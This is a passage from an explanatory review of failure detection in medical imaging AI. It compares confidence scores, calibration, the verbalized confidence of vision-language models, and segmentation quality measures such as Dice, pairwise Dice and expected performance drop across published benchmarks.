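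The team used convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, and vision transformers first trained on a large collection of photographs. The table shows the transformers' AURC in percent, where lower is better. The highest logit, a score from OOD research, skips the softmax step and so keeps information about the size of the logits.

| Model and test images | Softmax | Highest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
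|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON, familiar hospitals | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.123 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 6.25 | 6.10 | 9.51 |
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 1.42 | 2.35 | 2.14 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.90 | 7.90 | 8.34 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen kinds of known classes | 7.00 | 8.61 | 15.8 |
| Camera traps, new animals | 26.7 | 27.1 | 36.0 |
| House numbers, shown CIFAR-100 pictures | 5.32 | 5.20 | 4.92 |

On unseen kinds of known classes, the Mahalanobis distance had more than twice the AURC of softmax. At the new hospital, its AURC was about 50% higher than softmax's. It did better than softmax when a model for house numbers received everyday pictures. Jaeger and colleagues found that OOD scores did best mainly on new classes like these, which are unrelated to the original task. Even there, the advantage was small, and not every OOD score had it. When the CIFAR-100 model received house numbers, the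 Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than softmax (47.0% against 45.6%).

The general finding is less secure on the benchmark's medical dataset, CAMELYON. With convolutional networks, ConfidNet had a lower AURC than plain softmax at familiar hospitals (0.50% against 1.01%) and at the new one (13.2% against 14.3%). The DeepGamblers score had the lowest AURC of all at familiar hospitals (0.41%), but its AURC was 21.8% at the new one. Results on this dataset varied so much between training runs that the team averaged ten runs.

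Dropout caused an even larger reversal. With the transformer, averaging softmax over dropout runs improved AURC at familiar hospitals from 0.009% to 0.005% but worsened it from 6.25% to 30.4% at the new one. A developer who had tested only on familiar hospitals would have chosen the worse system for the new one. AURC alone doesn't show whether the decline came from the classifier or the confidence score.

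FD-Shifts also tested the idea that disagreement between predictions is especially useful for new classes. On new animals, with a convolutional network, mutual information (the measure of disagreement) should in theory have done better than the average entropy of the individual predictions, but it did worse, with an AURC of 21.8% compared with 17.5%. Across the benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues did not find that the two kinds of uncertainty were useful for different purposes, as expected in theory.

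### How rounding weakens the baseline

Softmax would have looked worse than it is if the researchers had used the default 32-bit arithmetic, which creates tied scores by rounding probabilities very close to 1. With two classes, a logit that leads the other by 18 gives a probability of about 0.999999985, and a lead of 25 gives about 0.99999999999. 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to 1, so the safeguard can't rank the two predictions by the size of their leads.

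The rounding problem grows as classifiers become more confident. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of predictions in 32-bit arithmetic and 2% in 64-bit. The softmax score's AURC was 0.348% in 32-bit and 0.095% in 64-bit, although the network and its predictions were the same. How much rounding worsens AURC depends on whether the tied predictions include errors. On CAMELYON, rounding affected about 15% of the transformer's predictions without changing its AURC.

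Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax, or dividing them by a constant to make the probabilities less extreme. Without one of these fixes, a new score can outperform softmax in published comparisons only because rounding has worsened softmax's results.

### Four medical tasks under shift

Bungert and colleagues ran this kind of test on medical images. They trained classifiers for chest X-rays, skin lesions, cells under a fluorescence microscope and lung nodules on CT. They created shifted test data by corrupting images with blur, noise, stretching and changes in brightness, and by holding whole groups of images out of training, such as one hospital's photographs or the nodules with spiked edges.

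The table gives some of their results, again as AURC in percent. The last column shows results for DeVries and Taylor's method, which trains a network to output a confidence estimate along with its class probabilities.

| Task and test images | Softmax | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, no shift | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 14.7 |
| Chest X-ray, new source | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
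| Skin, no shift | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.581 | 0.801 |
| Skin, new site | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.882 |
| Skin, unseen lesion types | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 45.5 |
| Cells, no shift | 13.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |
| Cells, new batch | 32.4 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 51.4 |
| Nodules, no shift | 6.69 | 5.80 | 5.77 | 4.99 |
| Nodules, unseen types | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 20.2 |

Softmax averaged over dropout runs was the best method overall, and no other score reliably beat plain softmax. On cells from a new batch, ConfidNet's AURC (lower is better) was almost twice that of softmax. DeVries and Taylor's method, which comes from OOD research, beat softmax on unshifted nodules but did clearly worse than softmax on unseen types.

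On the skin images, performance depended heavily on the kind of shift. Moving to a new site raised the softmax AURC from 0.544% to 0.799%, while unseen lesion types raised it to 49.3%. A model that guessed at random between two classes, with a useless confidence score, would have an AURC of about 50%. No method got below 45.5% on the unseen lesion types, so choosing a different score would not have made the system usable.

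The averages also combine opposite results within one kind of shift. The new-site row for skin covers two experiments, one holding out an American cancer centre and the other a hospital in Barcelona. DeVries and Taylor's method beat every other score at the American centre but lagged in Barcelona. Dropout made every score worse on darkened chest X-rays and better on brightened ones. A developer who tested only one new site, or one direction of brightness change, could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

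### Malignant lesions among the benign ones

To find out why errors got through, Bungert and colleagues built a tool called SF-Visuals. It takes the classifier's internal features for every image, compresses them to 50 numbers and then to three, and plots each image as a point. A user can colour the points by class, hospital or whether the safeguard caught the error, and click a point to see its image. The tool also sorts the errors by confidence and summarizes any group of images by dividing it into nine clusters and showing the image closest to each cluster's centre.

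When the team plotted the skin images from the American centre, some malignant lesions lay deep inside the cluster of benign ones. These were the small, bright, round lesions mentioned earlier, and ConfidNet gave high confidence scores to wrong predictions on some of them. The network represented them much like typical benign lesions, so neither uncertainty about the class nor distance from the training images gave much reason to flag them.

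Most silent failures in this plot, however, lay near the boundary between the two classes, where a good confidence score should be low. Those errors are a fault of the score, and a better one might catch them. Errors deep in the wrong cluster probably require different training data or a classifier with better features. (The plot can't settle the exact proportions, because compressing the features to three numbers distorts the distances between points.)

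Scores can also differ on a single error. In one example from another clinic, softmax gave a model's wrong prediction low confidence and would have caught it, while DeepGamblers gave the same prediction high confidence.

### What it means that softmax wins

Softmax wins these comparisons because it is rarely far behind, though it is often not the best score on a particular dataset. On lung nodules without shift, training the network with the DeepGamblers method and then using softmax with dropout cut AURC from 6.69% to 3.97%. On corrupted scans, the same change raised it from 8.18% to 9.04%. A hospital with enough of its own labelled images may well find a better score than softmax, but it can't identify that score from a published ranking. Traub and colleagues also warn against picking a score by rank alone, because resampling the test images can change a method's rank considerably.

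Even the best-performing score may not catch most errors. On chest X-rays from a new source, an AURC of 23.1% means nearly one in four accepted predictions was wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. Bungert and colleagues found substantial rates of silent failure in three of their four tasks and concluded that none of these systems was reliable enough for high-stakes medical use.

### Newer scores and foundation models

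The softmax baseline has remained hard to beat, and *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still describes elaborate alternatives as rarely better for failure detection. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report the strongest evidence so far that a newer score can do better. They argue that softmax misses some changes in an image's features because those changes barely affect the class probabilities. A colour cast that doesn't change the diagnosis would be one example. Their score, CANARY, measures how typical the part of the features that softmax misses is for the predicted class.

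CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift on a version of AURC, and in 379 on AUROC. The tests used five networks, and all settings were chosen on familiar images alone. CANARY helped most where softmax was weakest, including on photographs selected or staged to be difficult. Its results were much more consistent than those of any alternative in the earlier benchmarks, which suggests that distance can add useful information to class probabilities when a score is designed to catch errors. But all the tests used everyday images, so they don't show whether CANARY would catch the malignant lesions that look typically benign, which may have nothing unusual in any part of their features.

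Many developers of medical classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from a huge image collection, and train only a small classifier on top. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested 15 such networks on images of white blood cells in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* They trained the small classifiers on images from one source and tested them on images from three others, which used different preparation methods and imaging devices, including a smartphone attached to a microscope.

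At the original source, all 15 networks scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on a measure of accuracy that weights each cell type equally. Their scores fell by 34% to 72% at the other sources. The network that scored highest at the original source, one specialized for blood cells, ranked tenth at the source where the ranking changed most. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.004 to 0.35.

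The team then tried temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant chosen on labelled images. A constant fitted at the original source only reduced the error to 0.32, because the classifiers were already well calibrated there. A constant fitted at the new source reduced it to 0.07, but this requires labelled images from each new scanner.

These calibration results matter for a hospital that sets a fixed confidence threshold, but they don't measure whether the scores still ranked errors below correct predictions. If predictions with 95% confidence were nearly always right on the old scanner and are often wrong on the new one, the same threshold will let many more errors through, even if the ranking is still good.

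Recalibrating at the original hospital can make this worse. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* moved two chest X-ray classifiers from one American dataset to another. Both had been slightly underconfident on the original data, so temperature scaling made their probabilities more extreme. On the new data, this raised average confidence in wrong predictions for both models and both diseases tested, for example from 0.721 to 0.764 for fluid around the lungs. The mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures, which are somewhat uncertain because the study set its temperatures on only 202 images.

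*PRISM* (2026) extends this kind of testing to pathology, with eight foundation models and 20 transfers between pairs of hospitals in a five-hospital lymph node dataset. It examines accuracy, calibration and transfer together and varies how many labelled images the developer has.

### Asking a model how sure it is

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. It doesn't have to be trained for a particular diagnosis, and a user can ask it how confident it is. A developer with access to the model's internals can also get a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, or by asking the question several times and counting how often the answers agree.

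The studies so far have tested open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) with at most 38 billion parameters. They don't show how well the largest commercial models would do.

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from three families on questions about radiology images and found that all eight were overconfident. The largest version of Qwen3-VL answered 65% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 95%, measured by agreement among 20 answers. Larger models were more accurate in some families but no better calibrated, and asking a model to reason step by step didn't reliably help either.

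Calibration was easy to repair with labelled examples. For stated confidence on yes-or-no questions, a standard correction reduced the average calibration error of the mid-sized models from 0.243 to 0.038. The correction keeps the order of the scores, so it could not improve failure AUROC, which was often poor:

| Model and question type | Agreement among answers | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
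| Qwen3-VL-8B, yes or no | 0.551 | 0.600 |
| InternVL3-8B, yes or no | 0.663 | 0.522 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, open | 0.643 | 0.710 |
| InternVL3-8B, open | 0.764 | 0.614 |

Neither method of measuring confidence was better for both models. To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues added a second signal, which measures how much disturbing the image changes the answers. If the answers hardly change, the model may be answering from the question alone. Adding the second signal raised failure AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across all eight models, with a gain of 10.1 points for stated confidence on open questions.

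### Tumours on brain scans

A safeguard matters more for questions like "is there a tumour?" than for questions like "which organ is this?" *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models on 3,888 brain MRI slices, asking whether each contained a tumour or gross abnormality. Of these slices, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 70% of those had a marked lesion or treatment-related change. The other 2,682 slices came from healthy volunteers.

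The team tried every possible threshold on the models' stated confidence, even using the right answers to choose the best one. On the glioma patients, no threshold brought any model's error rate on accepted answers down to 5% or less. With 10% errors allowed, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and every other model could keep at most 2.5%.

All the models gave high confidence scores. MedGemma-4B, a general model adapted for medicine, had an average confidence of 0.95 but missed more than half of the lesions. Confidence also hardly changed with lesion size. Qwen3.6-27B found the largest lesions nearly twice as often as the smallest, but its average confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), an earlier audit of six of the same models, found that the most accurate of the six was also the most confident when wrong, at 0.968 on average.

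The main reason is that confidence depended more on which answer a model gave than on whether it was right. Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 0.969 for correct "yes" answers, 0.970 for wrong ones, and 0.905 for "no" answers of either kind. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate the two effects with an identity from probability theory:

- Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ_yes − μ_no)(PPV − NPV) + the part within each answer

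Here c is the confidence, and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their covariance is positive if correct answers tend to have higher confidence. The share of "yes" answers is q, and μ_yes and μ_no are the average confidences of "yes" and "no" answers. PPV is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and NPV is the share of "no" answers that are right. The last part is close to zero if right and wrong answers of the same kind ("yes" or "no") have about the same confidence, as with Gemma-4-12B.

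With that model's published figures, the first part works out at roughly:

- Glioma patients: 0.52 × 0.48 × 0.065 × (0.83 − 0.44) ≈ +0.006
- Healthy volunteers: 0.475 × 0.525 × 0.065 × (0 − 1) ≈ −0.016

For all eight models, the correlation between confidence and correctness changed sign between the patients and the volunteers. High confidence goes with being right among the patients, because "yes" is usually the right answer there, but with being wrong among the volunteers, because every "yes" there is a false alarm.

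The two sets of scans also differ in other ways (only the volunteers' images still show the skull), so the team used the glioma slices alone to calculate how often "yes" answers would be wrong if lesions were rarer. When 70% of these slices have a lesion, 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers are wrong. If only 10% had one, 81% of its "yes" answers would be wrong, even though the model would recognize lesions just as well.

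A rule that ignores confidence is therefore a useful comparison. With 20% errors allowed on the glioma slices, a system could use the best confidence threshold or accept all the answers of one kind:

| Model | Slices kept by confidence threshold | Slices kept by accepting one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.8% | 0% |

For the first two models, accepting every "yes" works better than using a confidence threshold. For Qwen3.6-27B, 20.2% of "yes" answers were wrong, so the threshold only had to remove a few of them to meet the target. Its result is therefore weak evidence for using confidence.

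Some of the counted errors may be debatable, because the labels come from outlines that experts drew using several types of scan, and a lesion may not be visible on the one slice the model saw. The team repeated the test on four models, using only large lesions and negative slices far from any lesion. No threshold met the 5% error target in this test either, but with 20% errors allowed, GLM-4.6V-Flash kept 56% of slices, up from 2.5% in the original test. The failure to meet the 5% target is therefore a fairly solid result, while results for looser targets depend a lot on the choice of images.

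### When nearly every answer has the same confidence

A model can also fail to rank its errors because it gives almost the same confidence score every time. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) compared the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma with Gemma-3, the general model it was built from. Both models sorted small images of colon tissue into nine types. The images came from the dataset Bernhardt and colleagues used, including its external test set, which comes from different patients.

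MedGemma gave the same confidence for 96% of the images. Its failure AUROC was 0.499 on the first set and 0.528 on the external one, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Gemma-3 used nine different confidence values and reached a failure AUROC of 0.70, although it was less accurate than MedGemma on the first set (35.5% against 40.6%). Neither model is accurate enough for this task. Bernhardt and colleagues' small network, trained specifically on this kind of tissue, classified 83.8% of the external images correctly at a much lower resolution.

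Sinhal and colleagues then asked MedGemma the question in five different ways and counted how often it gave the same answer. They measured the accuracy of the accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage. Deferring the images with the least agreement raised this average by 0.123 over random deferral on the first set and by 0.106 on the external one. A perfect ranking would have raised it by about 0.36 on the first set. This method needs five answers per image but no access to the model's internals.

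MedGemma's stated confidence did help under one prompt, which told the model to reason in steps and gave rules for telling similar tissues apart. With that prompt, it improved accuracy by 0.112 and 0.141. The team had chosen its standard prompt because it classified best in a small pilot, without checking the confidence scores. A developer who tunes a prompt only for accuracy can lose the safeguard without noticing.

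Training can also make a model's stated confidence more reliable. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, fine-tuned two small vision-language models, including a version of MedGemma, with a penalty for confidence that didn't match correctness. They also varied whether the models received the image and whether the question was intact, to teach them to rely on what they could see. On three sets of medical questions, calibration error fell by at least 60% and the models got at least 26% better at separating right from wrong answers, without losing accuracy.

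### How many answers can a hospital accept?

A hospital also needs to know whether its threshold will hold for future cases. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, tested nine ways of estimating confidence on five vision-language models. For each, they used labelled questions to look for a threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 20%, with 95% probability, on new questions of the same kind. They call the share of answers above such a threshold the certified coverage.

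The table shows four of the nine methods, with one threshold for all five models. SLAKE has questions about X-rays, CT and MRI, and PATH-VQA has questions about pathology. BICR is a small network that reads the model's internal signals and learns from comparisons between real and blank images.

| Method | Failure AUROC, SLAKE | Certified coverage, SLAKE | Failure AUROC, PATH-VQA | Certified coverage, PATH-VQA |
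|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.659 | 11.5% | 0.651 | 0% |
| Asking the model to rate its answer | 0.632 | 0% | 0.573 | 0% |
| Average over rephrased questions | 0.634 | 3.6% | 0.641 | 0% |
| BICR, trained on everyday images | 0.695 | 6.0% | 0.589 | 0% |

BICR had the best failure AUROC on SLAKE, but simple word probabilities certified almost twice as many answers, because certification depends on how few errors are among the most confident answers. The share of answers certified was low partly because the same threshold was used for five models of very different accuracy. For each of the three most accurate models taken separately, the best method certified about half of the SLAKE answers.

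A confidence cut-off of 0.8 might seem reasonable to a hospital with no labelled questions, but more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong in 12 of the 28 combinations of method, model and dataset where it accepted any. These results cover the two internal-signal methods tested this way.

Local labels helped. Retraining BICR on half of 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions and setting its threshold on the other half raised certified coverage from 6.8% to 37.6%. With fewer labels, retraining could lower coverage. For one model with 500 questions, using all of them to set the threshold certified 48.7% of answers, while splitting them between retraining and threshold-setting certified 5.1%. At a 5% error limit, neither approach certified any answers.

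The team also checked whether confidence falls when a model ignores the image. On a third set of questions, some answers stayed the same after they replaced the medical image with an unrelated everyday photograph. None of the trained methods gave these answers lower confidence, even after retraining on medical questions. The only method that did asks the model whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence score.

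## What is a failure when the model draws an outline?

Many medical imaging models draw outlines instead of naming diseases. In segmentation, a model labels each pixel as inside or outside a particular structure, such as the prostate or a tumour. The pixels labelled as inside form a mask. Doctors use masks to plan radiotherapy, and researchers use them to measure organ volume.

A model's mask almost never matches an expert's exactly. The usual measure of how close they come is the Dice score:

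- Dice = 2 × (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in the model's mask + pixels in the expert's mask)

Suppose an expert marks 100 pixels as tumour and the model marks 80, of which 60 are also in the expert's mask. The Dice score is 120/180, or 0.67. A perfect match scores 1, and no overlap scores 0.

The same error in an outline lowers the Dice score more for a small structure than for a large one. If a model draws a square lesion one pixel too small on every side, the score is 0.95 for a lesion 40 pixels wide and 0.78 for one 10 pixels wide. If there is nothing to outline, a single stray pixel lowers the score to 0. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) found that a model's worst outlines of the spleen on CT were mostly on slices that showed little or none of it.

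The score also doesn't measure whether a mask is good enough for its purpose. If the model draws the 10-pixel square at the right size but five pixels to one side, the Dice score is only 0.5. A researcher who needs the lesion's area would still get the right number, but a radiotherapy beam aimed at that mask would miss half the lesion.

### Cutoffs and degrees of failure

The simplest way to define a failure is to choose a cutoff. The spleen study counted any slice with a Dice score below 0.5 as a failure. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (González, Gotkowski and colleagues, 2022) used a cutoff of 0.6 for whole scans. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (Le, Tran and Le, 2026) instead counted the worst 20% of scans in each test as failures, so a fifth of the scans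 fail even if every outline is usable.

With a Dice cutoff of 0.6, a mask that scores 0.59 is as much a failure as one that scores 0.05. That is reasonable if the clinic treats them alike, for example because a technician redraws every mask below 0.6. But Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues point out in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) that many datasets have no natural cutoff, for instance because nobody knows how much the experts disagree. They prefer to treat failure as a matter of degree and define the risk of a mask as 1 − Dice.

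Selective risk is then the average of 1 − Dice over the accepted scans, and AURC follows from it as before. Failure AUROC no longer works, because it requires every mask to be labeled right or wrong. A rank correlation between confidence and quality would work, but it ignores how far apart the masks are in quality. Zenk and colleagues give the example of four masks with risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. If a score ranks them perfectly except that it swaps the first two, the rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.8. Swapping the last two has the same effect, though it hardly matters which of those two bad masks a clinician reviews first. AURC reflects this difference, rising from 0.335 to 0.435 with the first swap but only to 0.336 with the second.

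### Four requirements for a fair test

Zenk and colleagues set four requirements for testing safeguards on segmentation:

- Test failure detection directly, in a way that lets every relevant method compete.
- Take account of both the quality of the masks and how well the confidence score ranks them.
- Allow different definitions of risk, since the right one depends on what the masks are for.
- Use realistic causes of failure, especially new scanners and new patient populations.

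The first requirement rules out using out-of-distribution detection as a substitute for failure detection. They argue that when a hospital installs a model trained elsewhere, every scan from that hospital is technically out of distribution, but only some of the masks may be failures.

The fourth rules out another common shortcut, testing a safeguard on masks that researchers have deliberately damaged. Such masks may contain errors that no real model would make. They also can't be used to test a safeguard that relies on the segmentation model's uncertainty, because the model didn't produce them. Damaged masks may still be useful for training. *Diffusion-Based Quality Control of Medical Image Segmentations across Organs* (2025) trains its quality checker on them so that it doesn't learn patterns specific to one segmentation model.

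### From millions of pixels to one score

A segmentation network outputs a probability for every pixel, so each pixel's entropy is easy to calculate. A safeguard that accepts or rejects whole scans has to combine these entropies into one number, and the obvious way is to average them.

The average entropy depends on the size of the object. Networks tend to be unsure about pixels along the edge of a structure, where experts also differ slightly, and a larger structure has a longer edge. For example, a network might be certain about every pixel in a 100 by 100 image except the lesion's outermost ring, where each pixel has an entropy of 0.69. The average entropy would then be 0.0025 for a lesion 10 pixels wide and 0.0108 for one 40 pixels wide. The safeguard would send the large lesion to a clinician first, although an error of one pixel around the edge lowers the small lesion's Dice score far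 more.

Zenk and colleagues tried several remedies. One leaves out a band of pixels along the edge of the mask. Another divides the scan into small patches and uses the lowest confidence among them. A third trains a regression model to predict the Dice score from a few simple features, such as the mask's size and its number of separate pieces.

Pairwise Dice, which Roy and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids averaging pixels altogether:

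1. Train an ensemble of networks, or run one network several times with dropout.
2. Have each produce its own mask of the same scan.
3. Calculate the Dice score between every pair of masks. Five masks make ten pairs.
4. Average these scores. If there are several structures to outline, average over those as well.

Suppose three networks mark 100, 90 and 80 pixels. The first two masks share 85 pixels, the first and third share 60, and the second and third share 55. The three Dice scores are 0.89, 0.67 and 0.65, and their average, 0.74, is the confidence score. Calculating it doesn't require an expert's mask. Pairwise Dice doesn't have the bias described above, because it measures disagreement relative to the size of the structure. If two networks differed by one pixel all around the edge, their Dice score would be 0.95 for the large lesion and 0.78 for the small one.

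### Results on five kinds of scan

Zenk and colleagues compared these scores on five public collections of 3D scans, plus a simplified set of 2D brain images with artificial corruptions. They also tested three methods that give a score for the whole scan directly:

- Quality regression trains a second network to predict the Dice score from the scan and its mask.
- The Mahalanobis distance, in the version that González and colleagues developed, uses the segmentation network's own features.
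- A variational autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce correct masks, measures how poorly a new mask fits the pattern of the correct ones.

The table shows some of the results as AURC in percent, where lower is better. The first three scores use masks from a single network, and the last two use masks from an ensemble of five.

| Scans and shift | Average entropy | Mahalanobis distance | Quality regression | Average entropy, ensemble | Pairwise Dice, ensemble |
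|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, more low-grade tumours | 20.1 | 15.3 | 11.5 | 16.6 | 10.5 |
| Heart, other scanner makers | 14.8 | 15.0 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| Prostate, other hospitals | 27.3 | 33.7 | 31.9 | 23.4 | 23.0 |
| COVID-19 lung lesions, other hospitals | 36.5 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Kidney tumours, no shift | 16.1 | 15.1 | 9.8 | 14.3 | 8.4 |

Pairwise Dice with an ensemble was the most reliable score, closely followed by pairwise Dice with dropout. Part of the ensemble's advantage comes from drawing slightly better masks, so the fairest comparison is between the last two columns, where the masks are the same. Pairwise Dice lowered AURC by about six percentage points on brain and kidney tumours and by nine on COVID-19 lesions, but made almost no difference on the prostate.

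The Mahalanobis distance was not among the best methods for finding failures. It did better than a single network's average entropy on three of the five collections and clearly worse on the prostate. When the team tested how well the same methods told familiar scans from shifted ones, it came first on most of the datasets. It also found failures among the COVID-19 scans better when the team judged masks by the distance between their edges instead of by overlap, so the ranking depends somewhat on what counts as a bad mask.

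Methods that need training were less dependable. On the prostate, with only 26 training scans, the regression model based on simple features had an AURC of 36.5% with the ensemble, much worse than averaging the entropy.

The kidney scans had no deliberate shift, but the networks still often failed on them, and a perfect shift detector would not have flagged those failures. Pairwise Dice caught many but not all, because it can detect only errors that the networks don't share. In one case, the networks agreed in marking masses outside the kidneys and even an additional kidney, so their confidence was high.

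### Recognizing a scanner by its grey levels

A very simple method can detect many shifts. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) built 13 tests around two segmentation tasks, outlining lung nodules on chest CT and vestibular schwannomas (benign tumours) on brain MRI. The shifted scans came from other scanners, patient groups or parts of the body, or had artificial defects. The team set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of the familiar scans and measured the false positive rate, here the share of shifted scans that the detector also accepted.

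Their own detector never uses the segmentation network:

1. Bring all scans to the same resolution, cut off extreme brightness values and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1.
2. Count how many pixels fall into each of a series of brightness bins. These counts form a histogram.
3. Compress the histogram into fewer numbers with principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps the directions in which the training scans vary most.
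4. Measure the distance to the nearest training scan, or the Mahalanobis distance to the training scans as a group.

The histogram method had an average false positive rate of 0.25. The best of the six established methods, which compares features from inside the segmentation network, had a rate of 0.31. The methods based on uncertainty ranged from 0.59 to 0.84.

But a histogram contains no information about location. Shuffling a scan's pixels at random would leave the histogram unchanged, so it can't show whether a mask's edge is in the right place. It can reveal which scanner produced the image, particularly in MRI, where grey levels have no common scale and differ between machines. Whether the difference matters depends on how accurately the segmentation network segments images from that scanner.

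The team also published the Dice scores, which can be set beside the detection results. These are the eight tests in which the shifted scans had the same kind of structure to outline:

| Shift | Shifted scans accepted | Average Dice, familiar scans | Average Dice, shifted scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, other scanners | 0% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| MRI, motion artefacts | 0% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| MRI, lowered resolution | 9% | 0.92 | 0.87 |
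| MRI, spike artefacts | 0% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| MRI, local image noise | 47% | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| CT, local image noise | 49% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| CT, elastic distortion | 15% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| CT, other scanners | 88% | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The first four shifts lowered the average Dice score by less than 0.1, and the histogram method caught nearly every scan affected by them. The other four lowered it by 0.18 or more. The method caught most scans with elastic distortion, but it missed about half of those with local noise and most of those from other CT scanners. A hospital that relied on it would have sent all its new MRI scans to clinicians for almost no benefit, while accepting most of the new CT scans on which the model did badly. Eight tests can't establish a general pattern, and the datasets may differ in ways other than the ones named, but the results show that a detector can catch every scan from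 a nearly harmless change of scanner and miss most scans from a harmful one.

### Weighing mistakes by lost quality

The same group then proposed a different way to grade shift detectors. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, argue that a missed scan should count only as much as it lowers the quality of the masks. Their measure is the expected performance drop (EPD):

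- EPD = average over the shifted scans of (S_0 − S) if the detector accepts the scan, and 0 if it rejects it

S is the Dice score of the scan's mask, and S_0 is the average Dice score on familiar scans. A lower value of the metric is better. The detector must still accept at least 95% of the familiar scans, so it can't do well by rejecting everything.

Suppose familiar scans average 0.90, three shifted scans also score 0.90, and a fourth shifted scan scores 0.30. A detector that rejects the three good shifted scans catches three quarters of the shifted scans, but its EPD is 0.60/4, or 0.15, the same as with no detector. If it rejected only the fourth scan, it would catch a quarter of the shifted scans and have an EPD of zero.

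The group regraded the methods on 11 of the shifts. The table gives averages.

| Method | OOD AUROC, CT | EPD, CT | OOD AUROC, MRI | EPD, MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity histogram | 0.89 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| G-ODIN | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Entropy | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| No detector | – | 0.38 | – | 0.05 |

On CT, where the shifts hurt performance a lot, the system did better with any of the detectors than with none. On MRI, G-ODIN had a high AUROC, but the system did slightly worse with it than with no detector. This may be because G-ODIN replaces the segmentation network's output layer, which can change the masks.

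Entropy went from the worst method on MRI to nominally the best. Many of the shifted MRI scans came from healthy people or from patients with a different tumour, so the correct mask was empty, and the network often produced an empty one. The group had set the entropy score so that an empty mask always counts as familiar. Entropy was therefore very poor at detecting the shift, but the system kept these correct results. The same rule would also accept a scan on which the network had missed a tumour completely, so it is not safe in general.

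EPD hardly penalizes a detector for rejecting good masks. In the example with four scans, a detector that rejects all four also has an EPD of zero, even though three of the masks are good. The histogram method achieves its near-perfect result on MRI in this way. Zenk and colleagues add that EPD still requires someone to label scans as shifted, and that it can't measure failures on familiar scans.

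It does allow one comparison that AUROC does not, between detecting shifted scans and making the model robust to them. When the group counted false detections on CT instead of using Dice, a network trained on artificially varied scans did best without a detector, and adding any of the detectors made its result worse.

### The case for feature distance

González and colleagues make the strongest case for segmentation safeguards that detect unfamiliar scans. They trained a network to outline COVID-19 lesions on 160 chest CT scans from several centres and countries, then tested it on 70 scans from two other collections. Its outlines on those 70 were often poor. People find these errors hard to notice because the lesions are scattered, hazy patches with no fixed shape. In one example, the team thought even a trained radiologist might not immediately spot the error.

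For each block of the scan, their method compresses features from the middle of the network and measures their Mahalanobis distance to the training features. It then averages the distances over the scan. It works with an already trained network and needs only one pass through it. With a threshold meant to accept 95% of the training scans, it accepted 4% of the scans from other collections, while the next best method accepted 77%. On the scans from other collections, it was also the only method that gave low confidence to the masks with a Dice score below 0.6.

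González and colleagues report that the method rejected many unfamiliar scans that the network had outlined well, and missed bad masks on familiar scans, where the lesions were small or unusual. On another 100 scans from a hospital, half of them from patients with other lung diseases, the method gave both groups similar distances, although the masks were much worse for the other diseases. The team accepts the false alarms because they consider it better to mark a good mask as uncertain than a bad one as confident, and any safe use of the model better than none.

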